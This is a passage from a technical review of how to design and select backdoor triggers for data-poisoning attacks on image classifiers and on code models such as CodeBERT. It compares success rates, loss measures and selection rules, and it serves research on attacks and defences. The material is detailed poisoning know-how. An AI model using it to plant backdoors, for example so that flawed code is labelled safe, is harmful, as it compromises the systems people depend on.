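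Earrings did worst on two of the networks. On DenseNet they worked better than white tape, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 63%. Wenger and colleagues found that a network trained with the earring trigger often mistook people without earrings for the target person. Some of the 85% success rate therefore probably comes from photographs that the network would have labelled as the target even without the earrings.

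The researchers attribute the earrings' poor results to their location. Size is an unlikely cause, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face and retrained the networks, the success rate rose to between 98% and 100%. On VGG16, moving the bandana and sunglasses down to the neck lowered their success rates to 72% and 81%. On DenseNet, the same objects still worked 95% and 100% of the time, but accuracy again fell, to 64% and 82%.

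Location doesn't explain every weak result. In another test, the researchers added 65 public figures to the data and poisoned only photographs of the original ten volunteers. The tattoos, sunglasses and bandana still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%.

Examining a clean model could have suggested that the earrings would make a weak trigger. Heat maps showed that networks with and without a backdoor relied mainly on the face, so an object beside it was unlikely to have much influence. But the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out Abad and colleagues' corner patch, which clean models also ignored.

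The difference may come from the layers that the researchers did not retrain. Wenger and colleagues started with networks trained to recognise faces, whose early layers may hardly respond to anything outside the face. Abad and colleagues started with general-purpose image networks, whose early layers are more likely to respond to a square in the corner even if the prediction doesn't change. If the early layers are frozen and none of their features respond to a trigger, the last layers cannot learn to detect it.

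Results from AlexNet offer some support for this. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, attacks succeeded almost 0% of the time, and success rose when they retrained more layers. They also compared the model's features for one image with and without a black patch. The 8% patch, which can make a successful trigger, changed the features more visibly than the 4% patch, whose success rate never passed 20%. The comparison covers only one image, and the paper is inconsistent about which AlexNet layers stayed frozen. Still, the results suggest that a clean model's features may show signs that a trigger will work even when its loss does not.

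### What the clean images teach about similar objects

Wenger and colleagues' results also show how much a neutral trigger depends on the rest of the training data. They tested 26 other accessories on networks that had learned sunglasses as the trigger, and these activated the backdoor 20% of the time on average. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three and retrained, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%. The correctly labelled photographs of people in glasses had apparently taught the network to respond only to the particular sunglasses in the poisoned photographs, so removing those three volunteers made the trigger much broader.

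A clean model might respond to sunglasses differently depending on whether its training photographs included glasses. But its loss wouldn't show how narrow a trigger a backdoored model will learn, because that depends on how the clean and poisoned photographs compare.

Later work has focused on making physical triggers more reliable. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes triggers that tolerate changes in size, angle and lighting. It also describes ways to find objects in existing image collections that could act as triggers, without staging new photographs.

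### Fixed patterns and patterns that vary

Huang and colleagues found that networks have more trouble with triggers that vary between images, and Abad and colleagues' results for two such triggers also fit this finding. SSBA hides a faint pattern computed separately for each image, and WaNet slightly warps the picture. At 2% poisoning, the highest success rates were 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for the plain patch. At 0.5%, the highest rates were 50% for SSBA and 12% for WaNet.

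Architecture affects the two groups differently. Wu and colleagues found that the BadNets patch worked especially well on VGG19-BN. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, whose triggers vary between images, generally worked less well on that network than on networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections may amplify the trigger's signal.

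They also measured how sharply a backdoored model's loss on triggered images changes when its weights change slightly. For several fixed patterns spread over the whole image, the loss was less sensitive than for clean images. For triggers that vary, it could be very sensitive, which suggests that small weight changes would disrupt those backdoors more easily. The loss was also very sensitive for the BadNets patch, even though its pattern is fixed.

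A clean model's average loss doesn't measure how consistent a trigger is across images. A fixed patch and a set of varying patterns get the same loss if they all leave the predictions unchanged. Even when a trigger strongly affects the loss, the average doesn't show whether it uses one shared pattern or changes each image differently.

### Failures caused by the victim's training process

A fixed pattern can also fail if the victim's training process damages it. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested attacks on victims who enlarge their training data with images from a generative model. Most existing clean-label attacks became less successful on average, with COMBAT's success dropping by 14.84%. In the main comparison, where the researchers tuned every attack to keep its trigger invisible, most existing attacks nearly failed.

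The likely reason is that the generated images don't reproduce the trigger accurately. A clean model's loss on images with the trigger intact couldn't have predicted this. A tester who knew about the augmentation could run triggered images through it before measuring the loss. But with a neutral trigger, the loss would be about the same whether or not the pattern survived, so the tester would have to compare the images.

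## When does a higher loss make a trigger easier to learn?

The argument that a higher loss makes a trigger easier to learn is strongest for clean-label poisoning. A poisoned photograph of a bird keeps its correct label, so a network can fit it by recognising the bird, without learning the trigger. If the bird is hard to recognise, the network is more likely to learn the trigger.

### Making the poisoned images harder to recognise

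Turner and colleagues designed their distortions with this in mind. For a photograph *x* with real label *y*, they looked for the nearby image on which a surrogate model has the highest loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\ell(x',y)$$

The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough for the label to still look right. Larger distortions made the attack more successful. Without them, the patch had no effect with fewer than 300 images.

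They also checked that the network was relying on the patch. During training on 300 poisoned car photographs, the loss on those photographs was about as low as on clean ones, and often lower. When they removed the patch but kept the distortion, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network had never learned to recognise the distorted cars. When all 5,000 photographs of a class were poisoned, the network misclassified the whole class whenever the patch was missing.

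Making the whole task harder may have a similar effect. Random cropping and flipping during training made the attack stronger when each image had a copy of the patch in all four corners. Turner and colleagues suspect that the network relied more on the patch because it also had to classify the altered versions of each image.

But a higher loss doesn't always help. The researchers also tried a generative network that blended each photograph part of the way towards another class. This also made the images harder to classify, but the attack was less effective than with the adversarial distortions, especially when they allowed large changes. They attribute this to the blended images being blurry, with few clear features of any class. A network can then fit them with only a weak link between the patch and the label, which isn't enough to override the clear features of an ordinary truck at test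 time. The adversarial distortions add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override them.

To test this, they added random noise to photographs of dogs before applying the patch. A little noise made the attack more effective, and a lot of noise made it fail. The loss can't be used to distinguish these cases. If a clean model gives "dog" a probability of 10% on a noisy image, the loss is 2.30 whether the other 90% is spread evenly over the other classes or is all on "cat".

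### A bound that favours a high loss

Turner and colleagues distort only the training images, and the patch itself stays the same. In the attack by Yu and colleagues, the trigger does the distorting, so the high loss goes wherever the trigger goes. They base the design on their upper bound for how often triggered images fail to get the target label. Leaving out constant factors, it is

$$\text{failure rate}\;\lesssim\;\lambda\left(\frac{R}{\rho_t}+\epsilon+\tau+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}+\text{terms that shrink with more data}\right)$$

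*R* is the victim network's average cross-entropy on the poisoned training set, and *ρ*ₜ is the share of target-class images that carry the trigger. The other three quantities correspond to conditions on the trigger:

- *ε* is the average probability that a clean network gives the target label on target-class images with the trigger. It is small when the loss on those images is high.
- *λ* measures how much the trigger differs between the target class and other classes. It equals 1 when every image gets the same pattern.
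- *τ* measures how much the effect of poisoning depends on the image. It is small when poisoning raises the target label's probability about as much for an image with the trigger as for the trigger on its own.

A high loss helps because poisoning must then raise the label's probability by more. Suppose the victim's network gives "bird" a probability of 99% on birds with the trigger, and a clean network gives it only 5%. Poisoning has then added 94 points. If *τ* is close to zero, poisoning adds about as much on a truck with the trigger, so the victim's network labels the truck "bird" with a probability of at least about 94%. If the clean network had already given the triggered birds 95%, poisoning would have added only 4 points, and we could conclude only that the truck's probability is at least about 4%.

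A high loss is enough only when the other two conditions also hold, and a trigger can work without one. Narcissus, for example, lowers the loss on target-class images instead and can still succeed. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it indicates what kind of trigger should work but doesn't predict a success rate.

Adversarial noise, which raises a clean network's loss as much as possible, makes *ε* small, but it differs from image to image and doesn't make *τ* small. Yu and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, *τ* is small if the trigger is a shortcut, meaning a pattern so simple that a linear classifier can separate images that have it from those that don't. Their trigger therefore combines adversarial noise over most of the image with a shortcut in the upper-left corner. The shortcut gets the smaller area because it needs little room, while adversarial noise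 has to disturb the parts of the image that matter for its class.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of at most 16 brightness levels, the combined trigger succeeded on 93% of images with a ResNet18, 91% with a VGG16 and 90% with a wide residual network. Under the same limits, the attack by Turner and colleagues reached 23% and Narcissus reached 50%. With their original settings, which allow a visible patch or a stronger trigger, they reached 96% and 92%. So the combined trigger is clearly better only when the trigger must also stay faint at test time.

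### Noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it

The simple pattern in the corner comes from research with a different purpose. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced error-minimising noise, which people can add to their photographs so that a network trained on them learns little of use. The noise makes the loss so low that the network learns the noise and little about the picture. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, from the same year, instead used error-maximising noise, which raises the loss of an already trained network. But networks trained on the altered images also do badly on ordinary photographs, because they too learn the noise as a shortcut.

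So a network can learn both kinds of noise, although one lowers its loss and the other raises it. Those papers altered whole training sets, but Yu and colleagues tested both kinds as backdoor triggers, on 1% of CIFAR-10. The table gives a clean ResNet18's true-label loss and the attack success rate at two trigger strengths, measured in brightness levels. The separation loss comes from a small two-layer network trained to tell triggered images from clean ones. It is the sum of two cross-entropies, so a network that can only guess scores 1.39.

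| Trigger | True-label loss (16) | Separation loss (16) | Success (16) | True-label loss (32) | Separation loss (32) | Success (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, same on every image | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Universal adversarial pattern | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 15.45 | 0.0001 | 92% |
| Error-minimising noise | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 4.22 | 0.00001 | 93% |
| Adversarial noise | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% |
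| Combined trigger | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 14.65 | 0.0001 | 99% |

These success rates include images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. Random noise at the lower strength therefore had almost no effect.

At both strengths, adversarial noise gives the clean model the highest loss of the five triggers but has one of the two lowest success rates. At 16 levels, its separation loss is close to that of guessing, so the small network could hardly tell which images had the trigger. Error-minimising noise is very easy to detect, but it leaves the clean model's loss fairly low, and the attack succeeded on only 30% of images. The combined trigger does well on both measures and has by far the highest success rate.

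Doubling the strength of a trigger always raises both its loss and its success rate. Part of any correlation between loss and success rate across triggers of different strengths may therefore come from strength alone. At a strength of 32 levels, random noise succeeds on 99% of images, while adversarial noise with more than twice the loss succeeds on 80%.

The name "error-minimising" can also mislead, because the noise minimises the error of a network that trains alongside it, not that of a clean model. At 32 levels, the clean ResNet18 has a loss of 4.22 on images with this noise, far higher than guessing would give. A tester with only a clean model would therefore see a strong version of this noise as a high-loss trigger.

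### Is the loss high because of the trigger or because of the image?

A high loss on a triggered image can come from the photograph or from the trigger. Suppose a clean model gives "bird" a probability of 20% on a bird photographed from an odd angle, with or without a trigger patch in the corner. The loss is 1.61, all of it from the photograph. If the model instead gives "bird" 99% on a clear photograph, and adding heavy stripes as the trigger lowers that to 20%, the loss is again 1.61, but nearly all of it comes from the trigger. Subtracting the loss on the same photograph without the trigger leaves the part the trigger adds.

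The distinction matters because the attacker adds only the trigger to the test images. The odd angle makes the poisoned photograph hard to learn but isn't carried over to the test images, whereas the stripes also hide the trucks that the attacker later wants misclassified. A clean model's average loss for a trigger, measured on ordinary photographs, does not reflect which images the attacker will poison.

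That choice can matter a great deal. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who supplies the images for just one class, such as someone sending photographs of their own face to a recognition system. Without images of the other classes, this attacker can't train an ordinary surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues first tested whether difficulty matters, using a surrogate trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They limited the poisoned images to those harder than 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the target class, and the attack's success rate rose as the images got harder.

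To find hard images without that surrogate, they took features from a pretrained network and selected the images least similar to their 50 nearest neighbours in the same class. This measure had a correlation of only 0.50 with the surrogate's measure of difficulty, but selecting images with it still strengthened the attacks. The table compares random and hard images for three triggers, with 5% of the target class poisoned and a ResNet18 as the victim. The Blended trigger mixes in a second picture, and SIG is a pattern of sinusoidal stripes.

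| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, hard images | Traffic signs, random images | Traffic signs, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 30.81% | 90.01% | 5.72% | 6.83% |
| Blended | 28.94% | 47.68% | 36.35% | 42.58% |
| SIG | 50.28% | 81.65% | 47.63% | 51.76% |

The patch gained the most on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that a neutral trigger does little to make an image harder, so it depends more on the image being hard already. On traffic signs, choosing hard images helped much less, and the patch still failed. The traffic-sign dataset has more classes, very uneven numbers of images per class, and little in common with the photographs used to train the feature network.

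The researchers also tried using a surrogate's loss directly. They trained a network to distinguish the target class from unrelated photographs, then poisoned the target-class images with the highest loss. This generally worked on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it was sometimes worse than choosing at random. With the Blended trigger and a VGG19, for example, the success rate was 16.58%, compared with 24.89% for random selection. An image with a high loss on a model trained to make different distinctions won't necessarily be hard for the victim's network.

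A test with Narcissus most clearly separates the effect of the images from the effect of the trigger. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 13.06% of the time when the images were easy, 56.16% when they were random and 89.65% when they were hard. The same method produced the trigger each time, so its clean-model loss on ordinary test photographs gives no reason to expect the gap of 77 percentage points between easy and hard images. The result for random images is well below the 97% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same number of images, which suggests that luck in the choice of images may explain some of the disagreement over how well Narcissus works.

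### Opposite rules for choosing which images to poison

Researchers have proposed several other ways to choose images, but they disagree on whether the images should be hard to classify. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, describe the main methods and test four of them on models that analyse computer programs.

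*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) counts forgetting events, the number of times during training that a network learns a poisoned example and then gets it wrong again. Keeping the examples that the network forgets most often matched the success of random selection with 47% to 75% as many poisoned images. *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023) replaces the full training run with a few passes through the data and uses the representation distance:

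$$d(x)=\big\lVert p(T(x))-e_t\big\rVert_2$$

Here *p(T(x))* is the list of probabilities that the network gives the triggered example, and *e*ₜ is a list with 1 for the target label and 0 for every other label. For cross-entropy, this distance equals the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the classifier's scores. On a clean model, it would therefore rank the patch from the earlier example above the stripes, unlike the target-label loss.

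Both rules select examples that are hard for the network to classify as the target label. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2024) ignores the label and compares an image's features with and without the trigger. It keeps images whose features change little, on the theory that the network then has to learn the trigger itself. Taking only the images that changed least left too little variety and could do worse than random selection, so the method discards those that change most and chooses at random from the rest. *Minimalism is King!* (2024) instead recommends selecting images in which the trigger causes a large change in fine detail.

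In the tests by Lee and colleagues, each rule worked for some triggers and failed badly for others. One task was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The attacker adds the trigger to pairs that do, and labels them as different. A model trained without poisoning classified about 8% of triggered pairs as different. When the trigger was a generated statement that never runs, poisoning randomly selected pairs raised this to between 54% and 99.6%, depending on the poisoning rate. Selecting by representation distance, which picks the examples furthest from the target label, never got above 8.7%.

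Lee and colleagues think the rule picked the pairs that most obviously did the same thing. The content of such a pair is strong evidence against the attacker's label, and it outweighed the trigger. The feature-similarity rule reached nearly 100% on the same trigger, but it failed when the trigger was a number rewritten as an equivalent expression. That rewrite changes the code so little that every example gets almost the same score.

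Forgetting events had a more basic problem in the code models, where the count was almost always zero or one and so was no use for ranking. In the original image experiments, networks forgot 16.9% of the poisoned examples at least twice. The code models forgot at most 4.8% twice and none three times, probably because training took only three to five passes through the data instead of 60.

### Removing the trigger to isolate its effect

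Lee and colleagues propose a score that separates the trigger's contribution from that of the example. They take a program with the trigger, make a second version in which the trigger is blanked out, and measure how much the target label's log-probability changes:

$$S(x)=\left|\log p_t(x_{\text{trigger}})-\log p_t(x_{\text{blanked}})\right|$$

An example's score is the size of the change in its target-label loss when the trigger is replaced. For an inserted statement, the method replaces each piece with a neutral placeholder, because deleting the statement would shift all the code that follows. For a renamed function or rewritten number, it substitutes a harmless alternative. Examples with a large change score highest because the trigger has more influence on them.

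The table gives success rates for a model that looks for security flaws in code. The attacker wants the model to label flawed code as safe. The poisoning rate is 0.1%, or 21 examples.

| Trigger | No poisoning | Random examples | Representation distance | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement that never runs | 56.71% | 60.59% | 68.07% | 70.68% |
| Generated statement that never runs | 55.83% | 58.26% | 65.42% | 73.94% |
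| Assertion that is always true | 50.78% | 57.37% | 56.49% | 61.06% |
| Renamed function | 63.43% | 89.18% | 90.17% | 92.83% |
| Rewritten number | 58.13% | 53.80% | 55.64% | 61.33% |

The counterfactual score ranks first for all five triggers. Some of the leads are small, and repeated runs varied by several points, so the consistent ranking is stronger evidence than any single row. The advantage mostly disappears at higher poisoning rates. When the task was comparing two pieces of code, the score was the only selection rule that worked with every trigger. It also reached 80% to 87% with the rewritten number, where representation distance and feature similarity failed.

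The researchers also tested whether the comparison is needed by ranking examples only by the target label's log-probability on the triggered code, which is the target-label loss with its sign reversed. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, this ranking reached 62.82% for the rewritten number, compared with 67.78% for the full score and 60.41% for random selection. For the fixed statement, the full score and the simpler version differed by only 1.3 points, well within the variation between runs. So the comparison with trigger-free code seems to help most when the trigger is subtle.

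The score comes from a model that has already trained for one pass on data containing the poisoned examples, so it is not a clean-model test. When Lee and colleagues measured the same change on a model trained without poisoned data, it was 15 to 25 times smaller for the three triggers they checked. Nearly all of the measured effect appears only once the model has started to learn the backdoor. A tester could do the same subtraction with a clean model, but the change would be very small for neutral triggers like these.

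### Hard images with the wrong trigger

A network may fail to learn the trigger even from very hard images. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests clean-label attacks on active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects unlabelled images for people to label, usually those for which its predictions are least certain. The model tested already worked well on ordinary photographs and then had to adapt to corrupted ones.

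The pool of new images contained only corrupted pictures that the model misclassified. The model therefore gave the true label a probability below one half on every picture, so the loss was above 0.69. The attack chose the target-class images the model was least certain about and altered them to make it even less certain, so that the model would select them for training.

Zhi and colleagues compared the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues with a trigger of sinusoidal stripes. With 1% of the pool poisoned, the label-consistent attack succeeded about 10% of the time, even when the researchers put every poisoned image into the first round of training. In that same control experiment, the stripes succeeded almost every time. Zhi and colleagues interpret the 10% result as no effect. With ten classes, an attack with no effect would score 10% if the count includes images from the target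 class.

The paper's text gives CIFAR-10 as the source of these figures, but the graph's caption gives SVHN, the house-number photographs. SVHN seems more likely, because the label-consistent attack worked well on birds in the class-by-class results for CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, that attack stayed below 30% for more than half of the classes, while the stripes passed 50% for more than half.

Difficulty can't explain why the stripes did better than the patch. Both triggers went onto hard images, and the label-consistent attack adds an adversarial distortion that should make its images even harder. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the stripes are a stronger and more learnable trigger because they cover the whole image, whereas the patch is small and local. The pool may also have removed the usual advantage of hard images. When the clean images are all hard too, the poisoned ones no longer stand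 out as the ones the network can't fit without the trigger.

The stripes did benefit from uncertain images, but apparently for a different reason. Making the images more uncertain seems to have helped mainly by getting them into the training set. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, the attack succeeded 48% of the time when the model picked the images in which it had least confidence, and 16% when it picked at random. However, it selected 96% of the poisoned images in the first case and only 9% in the second. When the researchers forced all the poisoned images into the first round, success was 46%, so the added uncertainty seems to have done little to make the trigger easier to learn once the images were in the training set.

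## How well does the loss rank triggers, and do other measures do better?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how well the loss ranks triggers. For such a test, a researcher would measure a clean image classifier's loss on each of a few dozen triggers, train models on data poisoned with each one, and compare the ranking by loss with the ranking by how well the triggers worked. The closest data come from small tables in papers on other questions.

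Yu and colleagues compared five triggers at two strengths and included a clean ResNet18's true-label loss. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 if they match to −1 if one is the reverse of the other, with values near 0 if they are unrelated. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between loss and attack success is 0.20 at a strength of 16 brightness levels and −0.67 at 32. The separation loss, which measures how easily a small network can tell triggered images from clean ones, does better. Its correlations are 0.60 and 0.46 when lower values are ranked as better. But five triggers are too few to rule out chance, since a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would occur by luck about 8% of the time.

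*Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) measures how much a network's output varies near triggered images, rather than its loss. It finds that backdoors work better where the output varies less, with Pearson correlations of −0.77 and −0.58 in two experiments. However, the networks already contained the backdoor, so the measure can't help a tester who wants to avoid training backdoored networks.

### Trigger Sensitivity in code models

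The closest test of a predictor comes from Ye and colleagues, who work with models that analyse computer programs. Their triggers are mostly unusual ways of writing ordinary code, such as "i = i + 1" instead of "i++". They score each trigger by its Trigger Sensitivity, the relative fall in the loss on poisoned examples between the first pass through the data and pass *k*, which is usually the second or third:

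$$TS(t,k)=\frac{\bar L^{1}(t)-\bar L^{k}(t)}{\bar L^{1}(t)}$$

Here *L̄ʲ(t)* is the average loss after pass *j* on training examples that carry trigger *t*, measured against the attacker's label. The sensitivity is 0.9 if the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.2, and −2 if it rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

The experiments tested fifteen triggers on each of two tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection) and finding flawed code (defect detection). The model was CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter language model for code, trained for three passes over data of which 1% was poisoned. The Pearson correlation between sensitivity and attack success was 0.84 for clone detection (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.94) and 0.79 for defect detection (0.47 to 0.93). Spearman correlations calculated from the same results are a little lower, at 0.77 and 0.70.

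The clone-detection result is weaker evidence that sensitivity can rank triggers than the correlation suggests, because eight triggers succeeded more than 99% of the time, five succeeded less than 4% of the time, and only two fell in between. Sensitivity mostly separated the triggers that CodeBERT had learned from those it hadn't. One serious exception was defining each variable where the program first uses it, which had a sensitivity of 0.72 but never succeeded as a trigger.

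Some of the failed triggers had strongly negative scores. For the lowest, −1.92, the loss nearly tripled after the first pass. CodeBERT was presumably learning the real task, which made it more confident in the true answer and less likely to predict the attacker's label.

Success rates on defect detection were more spread out, from 25% to nearly 100%, so that task is a better test. The three triggers with the highest sensitivity were also the three most successful. Among the eight with the lowest sensitivity, success ranged from 25% to 43%, and sensitivity barely predicted their order. Some of that success may have nothing to do with the triggers, because a clean CodeBERT gets only 64% of this task right and so probably misses many flaws even without a trigger.

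Calling the score a prediction is also a problem because training lasted only three passes, so the sensitivity and the success rate measure much the same training run. A stricter test would take the score from one run and the success rate from another.

The paper contains the data for a rough version of that test. In a separate experiment with the same model, task and poisoning rate, Ye and colleagues measured eight of the defect-detection triggers again. All the success rates were 2 to 36 percentage points lower, but their rank correlation with the original sensitivity scores was still 0.73, and the top three came in the same order. Other results were much less stable. On clone detection, with 1% poisoning in both experiments, adding a short marker to variable names succeeded 3.9% of the time in the correlation test and 99.65% in the main comparison. A difference in training length might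 explain that gap.

Unlike a clean model's cross-entropy, Trigger Sensitivity is a relative change in loss, first measured after the model has already trained on poisoned data. It doesn't reflect how high the loss was, so it can be low for a trigger that the model learns very fast. If the loss is 0.02 after one pass and then falls to 0.015, the sensitivity is only 0.25, whereas a slower trigger whose loss falls from 2.0 to 0.2 gets 0.9.

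The idea should carry over to dirty-label attacks on images, since a network that quickly fits mislabelled pictures has probably found the trigger. It should work less well for clean-label attacks, because the loss on poisoned photographs of birds falls as the network learns to recognise birds. Measuring the loss on triggered photographs of other classes would avoid this. The loss can also miss an effective trigger. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the loss on images poisoned with the BadNets patch fell slowly even though the attack succeeded. Image classifiers also often train from scratch for 100 passes or more, so three passes cover a much smaller part of training than they do for a pretrained code model.

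Ye and colleagues also propose measuring the share of ordinary code that already contains the pattern, which requires no training. At a fixed poisoning rate, success fell as the pattern became more common in the clean examples, and averaged below 50% when 60% of them had it. This measure would not help rank most image triggers, because almost no clean image contains the exact pattern.

### Training briefly on each candidate

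Several attacks on image classifiers choose their triggers by briefly training a model on data poisoned with each candidate. They use the target-label loss, but they measure it on a model that is no longer clean.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) present an attack called LFBA in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*. Its trigger slightly changes a few of the broad, gradual variations in an image, which compression and blurring tend to preserve. To score each candidate trigger, they start with a partly trained evaluation model, train it briefly on images with that trigger, measure its loss for the target label, and add a penalty for the size of the change.

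LFBA succeeded on 99.88% of CIFAR-10 images at a poisoning rate of 5%. The results can't show that the search made LFBA better than other attacks, though the researchers credit it for LFBA's advantage. Six of the seven attacks in the comparison succeeded at least 97% of the time, and a fixed pattern of sinusoidal stripes, chosen without any search, reached 99.98%. A comparison with triggers picked at random from the same family, or by a clean model's loss, would show whether the brief training helps.

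*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), a related attack from the same group, starts with a surrogate trained only on clean data. Training a new model for every candidate trigger would take too much computation, so LADDER fine-tunes the surrogate on each one for a limited number of passes and records the loss. It then restores the clean weights before testing the next candidate, because the surrogate could otherwise still respond to earlier triggers and make the ranking unfair. LADDER reached at least 99% success on five datasets, but this again shows only that the chosen triggers work, not that the scores ranked the rejected ones correctly.

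*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a clean-label attack that alternates between training a surrogate on the poisoned data and updating a network that generates a faint trigger for each image. The generator therefore always works against a surrogate that has partly learned its current triggers. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, which is half of the target class, the attack succeeded 97.73% of the time. *COMBAT* reports that for small triggers, this works better than designing the trigger without alternating.

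COMBAT also uses a clean model, but to avoid triggers with a low target-label loss on it. When Huynh and colleagues trained the generator only to lower the surrogate's target-label loss and keep the trigger small, it tended to produce adversarial noise, which fools a model without any poisoning. They therefore added a clean classifier's true-label loss to the objective, so that the clean model still classifies a truck with the trigger as a truck while the surrogate classifies it as the target class. Ranking triggers by a low target-label loss on a clean model would favour the patterns that this added term excludes.

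Brief training, with three passes through the training data, takes roughly 50 times as much computation as measuring a clean model's loss, but only about 3% as much as a full run of 100 passes. Updating a network on one image takes about three times as much computation as making a prediction, so three passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are equivalent to about 450,000 predictions, and a full run is equivalent to about 15 million. Measuring the clean model's loss takes 9,000 predictions, one for each test image from a non-target class.

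By training a model on poisoned data, the tester learns how it responds to poisoned examples. Even a short run should start to reveal that the BadNets patch is much easier to learn than Marksman's triggers, a difference that didn't show in a clean model's answers. If the run uses the victim's likely cropping and flipping, it can also show whether the trigger withstands them. Lee and colleagues' scores for code models depend almost entirely on a single pass through poisoned data, which suggests that very little training can be enough.

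Brief training also misses triggers that the model learns late. A test that stopped after three passes would have rejected the patches in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, even though they eventually reached perfect success. Fine-tuning a surrogate that already knows the clean classes may favour different triggers than training from scratch. No one seems to have compared brief training with a clean model's loss on the same set of triggers, so the case for the extra computation is strong but indirect.

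### The backdoor learning slope

One can estimate the effect of poisoning from a clean model without training it further. Cinà and colleagues' learning curves plot the loss on triggered test images as the weight *β* of the poisoned examples rises from zero. The backdoor learning slope is the slope of this curve at *β* = 0, where the model is still clean.

To calculate it, they use influence functions, a method for estimating how a small change to the training data would change a fitted model. If *w* stands for the clean model's weights, the slope is

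$$\left.\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}=-\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(w)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(w)$$

The two gradients are of the loss on the triggered test images and the loss on the poisoned training images, both computed with the target label. *H* contains the second derivatives of the clean training objective, which measure how much changing each combination of weights would raise that objective. Cinà and colleagues rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1, with higher values for faster learning.

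The formula includes much of what the average loss misses. The slope is steep when the poisoned images pull the weights in a direction that would also help on the test images, which is more likely if they all share one pattern. It is also steep when moving the weights that way barely raises the loss on the clean data. A clean linear classifier ignores the pixel that is always black, but poisoned examples still produce a gradient for its weight, and only the penalty on large weights limits how far that weight moves. Under the squared loss, with a penalty of 0.1 and independent pixels, this weight contributes 11 times as much to the slope as the weight of a pixel with a variance of 1 would for the same error and the same change.

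However, the slope describes only the first small step of poisoning, so it can't show when extra poisoning stops helping. It is also hard to compute for a deep network, where *H* has a row and a column for each of millions of weights. Cinà and colleagues used it mainly to study how a classifier's settings affect its vulnerability, so its value for ranking triggers remains untested.

### Checkerboard: choosing a trigger without a model

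Checkerboard, the 2026 clean-label attack by Yang and colleagues, derives its trigger from a general assumption about photographs, without using a classifier or training images. The attacker needs images of the target class only to add the finished trigger to them.

The measure behind it is the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them. One group here consists of clean images *x*, and the other of the same images with a pattern *δ* added at strength *α*. For any way of combining the pixels into a single number, with weights *w*, the ratio is the squared difference between the group averages divided by the sum of their variances. The trigger's score is the ratio for the best possible *w*. Adding a fixed pattern shifts the average and leaves the spread unchanged, so the score simplifies to

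$$\max_{w}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[w^{\top}(x+\alpha\delta)]-\mathbb{E}[w^{\top}x]\big)^2}{2\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}x)}=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of clean images, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. In one dimension, a shift of 10 brightness levels has a ratio of 0.02 if clean images have a standard deviation of 50 in that direction, and a ratio of 2 if the standard deviation is 5. The Fisher ratio therefore rewards the same low-variance directions as the theories of Flynn and colleagues and of Wang, Kundu and colleagues.

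Yang and colleagues don't estimate *Σ* from data. They rely on the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so sharp differences between neighbours are rare. They also require the trigger to change all three colour channels equally. If *gᵢ* is the change to pixel *i*, between −1 and 1, the score becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

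Each pixel's neighbours are the ones directly above, below, left and right of it, and *λ* and *β* are positive constants (this *β* is unrelated to the weight in Cinà and colleagues' curves). The largest possible difference between two neighbours is 2, when one has the value 1 and the other −1. A checkerboard has this difference between every pair of neighbours, and it also gives every pixel the largest allowed change. For any positive *λ* and *β*, it therefore scores higher than every other pattern except the same checkerboard with its colours swapped, which scores the same.

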